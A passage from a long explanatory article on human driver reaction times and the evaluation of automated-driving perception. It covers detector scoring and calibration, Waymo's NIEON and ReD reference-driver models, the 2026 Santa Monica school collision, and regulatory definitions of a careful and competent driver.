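Olson and Sivak couldn't observe the moment when a driver first noticed the foam, so they had each driver travel the route again and point out where it had first become visible. They then measured the distance from there to where the driver had responded on the first run, and converted it into a time. But on the second run the driver knew about the foam and might have spotted it sooner.

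Green, who advises on crash investigations, argues that conditions in the experiment favoured a quick response. It was daylight, the foam was directly ahead, and an experimenter sat in the back seat. People take longer to respond when something comes from the side, partly because they have to turn their eyes towards it. Green cites a 2012 study, much closer to the situation at the van, in which vehicles parked along the road almost doubled response times to pedestrians who suddenly appeared.

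Other experiments have produced similar averages under similar conditions. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports a mean of about 1.1 seconds for unexpected objects on test tracks and open roads. Triggs and Harris, in *Reaction Time of Drivers to Road Stimuli*, objected that most early studies had told participants what to expect, which would make them respond faster than ordinary drivers.

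In a 2000 review, Green estimated that drivers typically take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to respond when they expect to brake, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common event such as the car ahead braking, and 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters their path. The psychologist Heikki Summala replied that response times depend on urgency as well as expectation. Johan Engström later combined published experiments on braking behind another car, in which average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap between the cars when the first one braked explained 88% of the variation between studies. Drivers who were further behind had more time to respond and took longer to do so.

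Deciding when to start timing a reaction is also difficult. Green describes a driver at 65 mph who sees a tollbooth a mile ahead and starts braking much later. Nobody would call that delay a slow reaction. Similarly, a driver may watch a car approach from a side road for several seconds before realising that it isn't going to give way.

Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed measuring response time from the moment the evidence first contradicts what the driver expects. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that the driver then accumulates surprising evidence until it justifies a response. Suppose a driver brakes hard once the probability that the child beside the van is stepping out reaches 10%. By Bayes' rule, each tenth of a second of evidence might triple the odds that the child is stepping out if the child bolts, but multiply them by only 1.3 if the child edges forward.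 The driver would then take longer to reach 10% when the child edges forward, and in both cases would still need time to move a foot to the brake.

| Driver's initial estimate that the child will step out | Child bolts | Child edges forward |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 0.1% | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |

The same driver, with the same threshold, can take nine times as long to decide in one case as in another. There is no single human reaction time, but engineers can still choose a cautious allowance when deciding how far ahead drivers need to see on a new road. The surprise-based account is more useful for judging whether a driver responded well in a particular crash, and it underlies some of the reference drivers used to assess automated cars. Its weakness is that an analyst has to decide what the driver expected. If the analyst marks the first surprising evidence half a second later, the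 same driver seems half a second faster.

### Whether drivers know how good they are

In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked 161 students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. About 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes placed themselves in the more skilful half. For safety, the figures were 88% and 77%.

Svenson asked people where they ranked in their group, and no more than half of a group can be in its better half. The common objection that most drivers can be better than average applies to comparisons with the mean. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the mean is two crashes and nine of the ten have fewer.

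Even so, the individual students may have had good reasons for their answers. One may value smooth steering and another caution, and each may be right by their own standard. In 2011 the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra pointed out that most people can also reasonably believe they are above the median. Suppose half of all drivers are good, with a 10% chance of a crash in ten years, and half are bad, with a 40% chance. After ten years, 75% of drivers have had no crash, and 60% of those are good drivers. Every crash-free driver could therefore reasonably think "I'm probably in the better half", although 40% of them are in the worse half. Svenson's percentages alone don't prove that drivers judge the evidence badly.

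Comparing drivers' ratings of themselves with their test results is a better check. In 2011 Horswill and colleagues found that older drivers' ratings of their own hazard perception didn't match their performance in a video test. An earlier study by Horswill and two colleagues found that drivers overrated themselves more on hazard perception than on controlling the car, as one would expect, since they get much better feedback on their steering.

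Self-ratings can also change when skill probably hasn't. In *Age Differences in Hazard Perception of Drivers*, younger participants rated their own hazard perception highest when the researchers had put them in a negative mood, while older participants rated theirs highest when in a positive mood. People can also lose ability without realizing it. *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist* explains that eyesight often declines so gradually that people notice only when the loss is severe.

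Drivers know some of their weaknesses. Pammer and colleagues asked their participants beforehand about motorcycles and taxis. The participants thought they were equally likely to meet either on the road but more likely to overlook the motorcycle, and they did overlook it more often.

General ratings like these don't measure calibration. A driver may correctly believe that people often miss motorcycles and still feel certain, at a particular junction, that nothing is coming. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask drivers for a probability after each clip. The drivers in Robbins's simulator gave no probabilities, but 24 times they pulled out in front of a motorcycle and then couldn't report that it was there.

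## Tests of what machine perception detects and how well it knows its own errors

Drivers rarely put a number on their confidence, but a neural network attaches a confidence score to everything it detects, so engineers can test both how often it is right and whether its scores match that frequency. They usually use thousands of road images in which people have drawn a box around every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian.

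### How engineers score a detector

A detector also draws boxes, and a program compares each one with a labelled box by calculating their intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box around a child is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the ratio is 0.6. If the detector's box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the ratio would be 0.33. Many tests require at least 0.5, so they would count this second box as a false alarm and the child as missed, although a planner that received the box would probably still brake.

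Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, which signal detection theory calls the hit rate. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Accepting boxes with lower scores usually raises recall and lowers precision, and average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. Suppose an image contains four people and the detector's five boxes, from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first person, 1 when it finds the second and 0.75 when it finds the third, because three of the first four boxes are right. The detector never finds the fourth person, who counts as zero, so the average precision is 0.69.

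In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) criticize average precision because detectors with very different strengths can get the same value and because it rewards adding low-scoring boxes. One detector averaged 86 boxes per image on everyday photographs containing about seven objects each. A car can't brake for every box, so engineers have to set a minimum score, and average precision doesn't help them choose it.

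Once researchers set a minimum confidence score for detections, they can report figures that are easier to interpret. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, reported such figures for Co-DETR, a leading detector with an average precision of 64.5% on everyday photographs. At the chosen minimum scores, Co-DETR found 77.3% of the objects, and 89.9% of its boxes were correct.

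### Misses that an average hides

If 100 pedestrians are each visible for two seconds to a camera that records ten frames a second, they make 2,000 appearances in total. A detector that misses each pedestrian in one frame misses 100 of those appearances, so it has 95% recall. A detector that finds 95 of the pedestrians in every frame and never finds the other five also misses 100 appearances and has the same recall.

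Whatever hides a pedestrian from a detector in one frame often hides the pedestrian in the next, because successive frames show nearly the same picture. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than they would be if misses were independent, in which case a detector with 95% recall would almost never miss 20 frames in a row. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m during one missed frame, and tracking software can usually bridge the gap by extending the pedestrian's earlier path. Over 20 missed frames, or two seconds, the car travels 28 m, and if the detector has never found the pedestrian, the software has no earlier path to extend.

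Averages also give a distant lorry as much weight as a child 10 m ahead. A detector that missed more nearby children could still score higher if it found enough extra distant lorries. Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues labelled pedestrians in driving images by age and found that the eight detectors they tested missed children more often than adults. A single score for all pedestrians hides this difference, which is probably partly due to children's smaller size.

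### Measuring calibration

Engineers test whether a network's confidence scores match how often it is right by sorting its judgments into bands of similar confidence and counting how many in each band are correct. The figures below are invented.

| Confidence band | Judgments | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
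| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of right judgments against average confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated network lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the network is overconfident. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgments in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

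where n_b is the number of judgments in band b and n is the total. For this network, it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 9 percentage points.

The result depends partly on where the bands begin and end, so *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses an adaptive version of the measure that puts an equal number of judgments in each band. Neither version is sensitive to errors in small probabilities, which matter because a driver should brake at even a 0.1% chance of a person. If a detector gives a probability of 0.01% in scenes where people are present 0.5% of the time, the gap is less than half a percentage point, but the car drives on when it should brake.

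Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number. Engineers divide every raw value by a temperature T before applying the softmax function:

score of class i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Setting T to 2 changes the earlier scores from 0.67 for a person, 0.24 for a bin and 0.09 for a shadow to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A person is still the most likely class, so the network makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of images kept out of training.

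In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Its expected calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much smaller network of an older design. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's calibration error to 1.3%. They thought the network was probably overconfident because a large network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and further training can still improve its training score by raising its confidence.

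Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the latest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that didn't use convolutions, the small filters that earlier networks slid across an image. Correcting a network that is already well calibrated may do harm. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes a drone detector with a calibration error of only 5.1%, which temperature scaling raised to 5.8%. The scaling also made tracking on colour video slightly worse. The tracker ignored boxes that scored below 0.3, and rescaling changed which boxes passed.

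### Objects that receive no score

Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a network that names the subject of a photograph. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) notes that a detector's confidence is linked to how accurately it places its boxes. A score of 80% could mean that 80% of boxes with that score contain the named object, or it could also reflect how closely the boxes fit.

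Kuzucu and colleagues compared detectors' confidence scores with how well their boxes fit the objects in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities. One detector had a calibration error of 20.3%, and the error was about 21% after temperature scaling. Isotonic regression, which uses a rising step function to match a detector's scores to the measured quality of its boxes, reduced the error to 9.0%.

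These measures cover only the boxes a detector reports. If it draws no box around the child beside the van, there is no score to check, and the miss doesn't affect the calibration error. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, point out that ordinary detectors give no probability that an area without boxes is free of obstacles. They built a detector that does, by estimating how many objects to expect in each part of the image. If the estimate for an area is m objects, the probability that the area is empty is e^(−m), the formula used earlier for crash-free miles.

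The researchers placed random boxes of 1,000 pixels on Cityscapes images and checked how often each box contained the centre of an object. The new detector's calibration error was 0.3%. A network of the same design that classified each pixel separately had an error of 22%, because it treated pixels as independent. If each of 1,000 pixels is 99.9% likely to be road, multiplying the probabilities gives a 37% chance that the whole box is clear.

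The 0.3% error is less impressive than it seems. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if it contains 20 objects, only about 1% of the random boxes will contain a centre. A model that gave every box a 99% chance of being empty would be well calibrated but useless, like the uninformative driver described earlier. The new detector is more informative than that, since its estimates peak where there are road users. But the error rose to 8% when the test was whether a box touched any part of an object, which matters more for driving. The detector's three versions also had an average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for a standard detector.

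### Recognising unfamiliar scenes

A calibrated score describes how often a network is right on images like those used to calibrate it. Engineers also want a warning when an image differs from those. One approach is to train several networks and check whether they disagree, as in the earlier example of five networks judging one shape. This multiplies the computing needed, and it gives no warning when the networks make the same mistake, as those Gottschalk and colleagues tested often did.

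Another approach measures how far an image is from the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests both approaches on satellite images obscured by cloud. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, left a calibration error of 40% unchanged. An ensemble of networks reduced the error but left a large part of it. Adding a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as cases get further from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. But distance helps only if the network measures it by features that matter. If its features mostly describe outlines, a child crouching in a dark raincoat may count as very similar to the bins.

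Oksuz and colleagues tested whether the scores a detector already produces can reveal unfamiliar images. They took the three highest-scoring boxes in each image and treated the image as unfamiliar if those scores were low. With a detector trained on driving images, an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty score than a driving image about 97% of the time. But the unfamiliar images contained none of the objects the detector had learned, and many showed wildlife or house numbers. The method would probably miss a sofa in a street with three clearly visible cars, because the cars would get high scores.

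### The conformal guarantee and its limits

Conformal prediction puts bounds around a forecast, with a mathematically guaranteed chance that they contain the true outcome. Suppose a planner needs a limit on how far a pedestrian may be from the position forecast for one second ahead. Engineers take 99 recorded forecasts that they didn't use in training, sort the errors by size and set the bound at the 90th smallest. They assume that the next case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all 100 cases were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being within the bound.

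In general, with n recorded cases and an allowed miss rate of α, engineers use the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Then

P(the true outcome is within the bounds) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds no matter how poor the forecasts are, because poor forecasts produce wide bounds. A planner may then have to slow down for people who are nowhere near the car's path. Higher guarantees also require more data, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 recorded cases.

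Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose sideways errors in daylight follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so that a bound of 0.82 m on either side covers 90% of them. If rain at dusk doubles the standard deviation, the same bound covers only 59%, and the calculation gives the planner no sign of the drop.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that engineers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to recorded cases that resemble the new conditions, provided they know how much more common such cases have become. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the bounds after each miss and narrowing them after each success. This keeps the long-run share of misses near its target even when conditions change, but it responds to misses only after they happen, and it needs feedback. A car can measure a second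 later where a tracked pedestrian went, but it gets no feedback about a pedestrian it never detected.

### Fog, darkness and strange objects

Kuzucu and colleagues measured how shift affects a detector trained and calibrated on clear Cityscapes images. Their error score combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test images | Combined error | Calibration error before correction | After isotonic regression |
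|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 56.8 | 20.3% | 9.0% |
| Artificial fog | 69.5 | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise, blur and other distortions | 80.5 | 21.4% | 16.4% |

The detector made many more errors in fog, but the correction fitted on clear images still worked. With the broader set of distortions, it lost more than half its benefit. Artificial fog is a fairly mild test because the streets, the camera and the objects stay the same. When the images come from a different source, a correction can fail completely. On everyday photographs, isotonic regression reduced one detector's calibration error from 12.8% to 1.3% when it was fitted on images from the same collection, but raised it to 14.2% when it was fitted on a different collection. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern for image classifiers, for which corrections helped under mild distortion but could increase calibration error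 under severe shift.

A detector can stay well calibrated even when its accuracy falls. Oksuz and colleagues trained detectors on one set of driving images and tested them on another. One detector's combined error rose from 54 to 73, and to 83 when they added fog, blur or noise, yet its calibration error stayed below 10%. The confidence scores for its detections were still informative, but the calibration error doesn't account for the road users it missed.

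Real darkness seems harder for detectors than real rain. In 2022 Zhijian Liu and colleagues at MIT tested a detector that combined cameras and lidar on nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Its mean average precision, an average over object classes, was about 68% in sunny weather and 70% in rain, but fell from about 69% by day to 43% at night. A lidar-only detector also scored far lower at night. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness can't explain the whole drop. The night scenes may have contained a different mix of objects.

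Unfamiliar objects can cause even larger drops. In 2022, Kaican Li and colleagues assembled CODA, a collection of 1,500 road scenes with hazards such as stray animals and debris. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects. Li's team deliberately chose difficult scenes, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a car would miss something on an ordinary journey. But it shows that a detector's high recall on cars and pedestrians is little evidence that it will detect objects that are rare in or absent from its training data.

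### Whether people and machines fail on the same images

Robert Geirhos and colleagues have compared people's errors with those of neural networks since 2018. In their first large comparison, people and three networks identified objects in photographs distorted by noise, blur or low contrast. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and were more accurate than the networks under nearly every distortion. A network trained on one kind of noise could beat people on that kind but do very badly on another.

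By 2021 the best networks matched or beat people on most of the distorted images. Equal accuracy doesn't mean that they made the same errors, however, so the researchers used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where a person and a network agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 images. By chance, they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, an agreement of 68%. If they are both wrong on 8, they agree on 76%, and κ is 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

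In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues found that different networks made very similar errors, but that a network and a person agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. The 2021 comparison found that networks trained on far larger datasets had more human-like errors, although people's errors were still more like one another's. Small differences in κ mean little because the measurements are noisy. Thomas Klein and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that researchers had been publishing κ values without margins of error.

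Part of the difference comes from which features people and machines use. When Geirhos and colleagues put an elephant's skin texture on the outline of a cat, people nearly always called it a cat, while standard networks of 2018 mostly went by the texture. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Changing the wording of the question moved the share of pictures that one model classified by shape from 49% to 72%, still well below people's 96%. The gap isn't inherent in neural networks, since an image generator adapted to classify pictures in 2023 went by shape 99% of the time.

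Deliberate tampering produces the clearest differences between human and machine perception. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues used road signs altered in two ways, either with visible marks or with noise that people can hardly see. People should be able to read both kinds, while earlier research suggested that image-recognition software would misread them. Garcia and colleagues didn't test that software themselves. An altered sign that software misreads in a single image may have less effect on a car that records it from many distances and has its location on a map.

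People become more reluctant to report hazards that seldom occur. A detector with a fixed minimum score doesn't change in this way during a drive, but if it was trained on too few examples of a rare hazard, it may be unable to recognise that hazard at all.

Two judges working together benefit from failing on different images. For judges with equal error rates, κ equals the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for joint misses, so a low value means that one judge will often notice what the other misses. But the photographs in these studies were distorted and mostly showed a single object, such as a cat or an aeroplane, which nobody had to find in traffic. The measured correlation may not hold for detecting children between parked vans.

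### From benchmark scores to crashes

If a detector misses 23% of the objects in a set of photographs, a car using it will hit a smaller share of pedestrians than that. Many of the missed objects are small or partly hidden, and the car gets more images as it approaches. Its radar or lidar may also detect what the camera missed, and most pedestrians stay on the pavement. Most published tests use research networks, whereas companies train their own systems on far more driving data. The results are therefore better evidence of which conditions cause difficulty than of how often a particular company's cars will fail.

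A very good score doesn't establish safety either. If a detector found all 3,000 pedestrians in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 under the zero-event bound. The bound also assumes independent cases, so 3,000 images of the same 100 pedestrians are much weaker evidence than images of 3,000 different people. Even with perfect detection, the car would still have to predict what people will do and choose a safe speed.

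In 2020, Jonah Philion and colleagues proposed a measure more closely tied to driving. It compares the path a planning program chooses when given the labelled objects with the path it chooses when given the detector's output. Missing a pedestrian ahead may therefore count far more than missing a parked car behind the vehicle, which barely changes the path. But the result depends on the planner. If the planner wouldn't have slowed down for the pedestrian anyway, the miss will count as harmless.

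## Putting a person and a machine in the same scene

Researchers compare how a person and a machine would handle the same emergency by reconstructing a crash on a computer and changing who is driving. They do this because no two drivers meet exactly the same emergency on the road, and tests on labelled images can't show whether a person or a machine would have avoided a particular collision. They use police reports, photographs, witness statements and the vehicles' data recorders to work out where everyone was in the seconds before the crash. They then replace one driver with an automated system or a mathematical model of a person and run the scene again. The change in outcome is their estimate of what a different driver would have achieved.

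Comparing the machine with the person who actually crashed makes the machine look better than it should. Drivers in fatal crashes are often drunk, drowsy or distracted, and crash files leave out similar conflicts that other people escaped. A reference driver avoids this problem because it faces the same conflict under the same conditions as the machine, but someone has to decide what kind of person it should represent.

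### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's established reference driver is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that nobody drives like this all the time. The simulated car drives as Waymo's software would until a conflict begins, and NIEON then takes over at the car's current speed and position.

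NIEON uses the surprise-based response timing described earlier. An analyst marks when the surprise begins and when the evidence of danger is complete. The interval between them is the ramp-up time, and

response time = a + b × ramp-up time.

Waymo fits a and b to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were watching the road. With invented values of 0.3 seconds for a and 0.8 for b, NIEON would respond in 0.7 seconds to a danger that took half a second to become clear, and in 1.9 seconds to one that took two seconds. It then brakes, reaching its maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in a little over a quarter of a second. The simulation also tests braking while swerving to each side, but excludes any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb.

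*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing the parameter *a* is much like choosing a faster or slower part of the human population. By choosing *a*, Waymo sets the difficulty of a test that its own software must pass.

Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran a driverless service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results. The researchers excluded heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph and streets whose layout had changed. That left 72 crashes, in which Waymo's software could replace 91 of the people involved, one at a time.

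In 52 of those cases, the original driver had started the conflict by doing something unexpected. The software didn't repeat these actions, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, the software had to respond to someone else's action. It avoided 20 collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early, and could do nothing about three in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required hard braking or steering, and only these could be used for a comparison with NIEON.

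Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The researchers estimated that the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%. Both avoided all seven conflicts involving pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic. The difference came from the other nine conflicts, at intersections, where the software avoided five collisions and NIEON avoided three. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact.

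A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, because the software did better in all six cases where either driver crashed. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the driver's path, so they are better evidence about left turns than about driving in general. The simulation included sensor noise and unusually slow processing, which put the software at a disadvantage, but Waymo built both the software and the simulator. The version that Scanlon and colleagues (2026) prepared for SAE International, an engineers' association, gives the same figures, so it too describes software from about 2022.

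A collection of human crashes also leaves out mistakes that only a machine would make, such as stopping on a fast road because of a shadow. Because NIEON takes its speed from Waymo's software, it can't show whether the software should have been driving more slowly. In one of the Chandler crashes, NIEON had a slightly higher injury risk than the actual driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit. Waymo's software, and therefore NIEON, approached at the limit.

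### A reference driver that can change its plan

NIEON responds once, with a fixed manoeuvre. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that keeps observing the scene and can change its plan. Three of the researchers work at Delft University of Technology and four at Waymo, which calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver (Waymo, 2026).

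Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, according to which people act so as to make what they observe match what they expect and prefer. The model compares possible plans by their expected free energy, which it tries to keep low:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value).

A plan has high pragmatic value if it is expected to keep the car moving in its lane without harsh braking or a collision. It has high epistemic value if it is expected to reduce uncertainty, as when a driver moves over to see past a van. Epistemic value made little difference in the conflicts that Schumann and colleagues tested, because the driver had few ways to find out what the other vehicle would do.

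In one simulated run, the model is driving at 34 mph, 1.5 seconds behind another car, which brakes hard. The model needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, partly because it can't detect growth in the other car's image below a certain rate. Surprise builds for another 0.6 seconds before it reaches the threshold for making a new plan. Moving a foot to the brake takes a further 0.2 seconds, so the total response time is 1.4 seconds.

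The model also has to predict what other drivers will do. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and at first treats those that obey the rules of the road as more likely. Once the other driver breaks a rule, the model considers a wider range of paths. If no escape looks safe, it may brake gently and wait for more evidence, sometimes for too long.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. They used published results from earlier studies for a car braking ahead, and a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds for an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane. In the experiment, 21 or 22 people faced each of three versions of the conflict. Most people crashed in the version where the oncoming car headed straight for them, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs.

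The researchers then tested the model with the same settings on a third conflict, in which another car turns right at a red light into the driver's lane. In a Canadian simulator, 26 people had faced each of two versions. Like them, the model usually avoided a crash when the other car started from rest and often crashed when that car arrived without stopping. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is good evidence that the match doesn't come from tuning alone, although the groups were small and people's responses varied more than the model's. The model matched people less well in one of the Leeds versions, where the oncoming car only partly entered the lane and the model typically steered at least half a second later than they did.

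An accurate model of people isn't necessarily a good standard for machines. When the researchers let the model evaluate ten times as many plans, its crash rate in the hardest Leeds version fell from 82% to 52%. When they removed its assumption that others would obey the rules, it avoided nearly every crash at the intersection. They kept both limitations because people seem to have them. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent" driver, but the researchers fitted it to people who took part in driving studies, not to people chosen for their care. Calling that level of performance competent requires a judgment about what to expect of drivers, which the fit to human data doesn't provide.

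ReD has a practical advantage over NIEON because no analyst has to mark when a scene became surprising, a choice that can shift NIEON's response time. Waymo has also released research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can run the model.

Waymo says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids the conflict, but the three conflicts in the paper mostly test what drivers do once another vehicle has created the danger. Schumann and colleagues say that the model still needs a way to perceive movement across the driver's path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also leaves out the effects of darkness and rain, and needs further work to handle several hidden road users, so it isn't ready to be used to predict how a person would cope with the child beside the van.

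### The collision outside a Santa Monica school

In the Santa Monica collision mentioned earlier, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school on 23 January 2026. Waymo said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6, and that according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company's statement didn't name the model or include the calculation. The model was probably NIEON, since the journal accepted the newer model only in May.

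NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact. The crash happened at about 8.30 on a clear, dry morning, after the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and driven away empty. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front of it.

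She came from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

Waymo's two impact speeds, 6 mph for the car and 14 mph for the attentive person, allow a rough estimate of how much later the person would brake. If both braked from 17 mph at 8 m/s² and reached the girl at the same point on the road, the car would have started braking about 3.2 m before that point and the person about 1.2 m before it. A car at 17 mph covers the two metres between in about a quarter of a second, so a delay of that length in the person's response could account for the whole difference in impact speed.

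If the car took 0.2 seconds to start braking, the person would have taken just under half a second, which is quick. The median driver in Olson and Sivak's experiment took about 1.1 seconds to brake for a strip of foam, and with that reaction time would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph. The 14 mph figure therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate how slowly people react.

Approach speed makes at least as much difference. The table keeps the two response times the same and changes only the approach speed.

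| Approach speed | Car responding in 0.2 s | Person responding in 0.46 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 21 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver approaching at 12 mph would have avoided the collision that the machine had at 17 mph, despite its faster response. The 0.2 seconds is a guess, and the calculation ignores the girl's movement. A car that arrived slightly later might have missed her even without stopping.

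In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman objected that a careful, competent driver would have adapted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route, and so wouldn't have needed an emergency stop. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, called on Waymo to release video showing what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA (2026) noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which were all reasons for caution.

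NIEON can't be used to answer Koopman's objection, because the model starts at the same speed as the machine. If Waymo's car had approached at 25 mph, NIEON would have too, and the machine would still have had the lower impact speed, 21 mph against 25. In Waymo's defence, its car was travelling well below the limit, and a person driving at the limit would have done much worse. Measuring how fast people drive along that street at drop-off time would show whether 17 mph was cautious by local standards, but not whether local drivers are cautious enough.

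According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, NHTSA is examining whether the car took appropriate care so close to a school, how Waymo's cars follow speed limits around schools, and how the company responded after the impact. The NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026 and had not named a probable cause.

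### The driver the law has in mind

Lawmakers also have to choose a reference driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, forbids them from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes simulating a skilled and attentive driver in the same scene to judge whether a collision is preventable. It leaves open whether its driver model is the right one.

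The regulation models how a competent and careful driver responds when another vehicle cuts in. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then builds up to a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². Anyone can check the calculation, and no analyst has to interpret the scene. But Scanlon and colleagues object that fixed response times don't account for how much people's responses vary with the situation.

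The choice of standard can decide whether a collision counts as preventable. Regulation 157's model was not meant for a child running into a city street, but with its delays, a driver going 17 mph in Santa Monica would have taken 1.15 seconds to begin braking and would have reached the girl before slowing at all. By that standard, no competent driver could have prevented the collision or reduced its force, whereas by Koopman's, a competent driver would have prevented it well before the girl appeared.

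Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act doesn't specify a reaction time for such a driver. British courts already use almost the same phrase to decide whether a person has driven carelessly, and they can convict someone for driving too fast for the conditions even within the speed limit. If regulators read the Act in the same way, they will have to judge how a machine approaches a school as well as how it brakes. The standard is also stricter than matching the average human crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers.

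The UN's newer rules, drafted for adoption in 2026, apply to automated driving systems in general, not only lane-keeping. The draft also uses a competent and careful driver as a guide, but relies heavily on a safety case, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. Authorities would audit this argument, test the vehicle and monitor its performance on the road. This approach is more flexible than a formula for cut-ins, which can't cover every city street. It also gives manufacturers more say in defining the competent driver, so regulators need the expertise to challenge a definition that suits the product.

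### A driving test for software

Outside testers can take some of that control away from manufacturers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a test with two parts. In one, the car faces set scenes, as in a human driving test. In the other, it drives through continuous traffic so that testers can estimate its crash rate.

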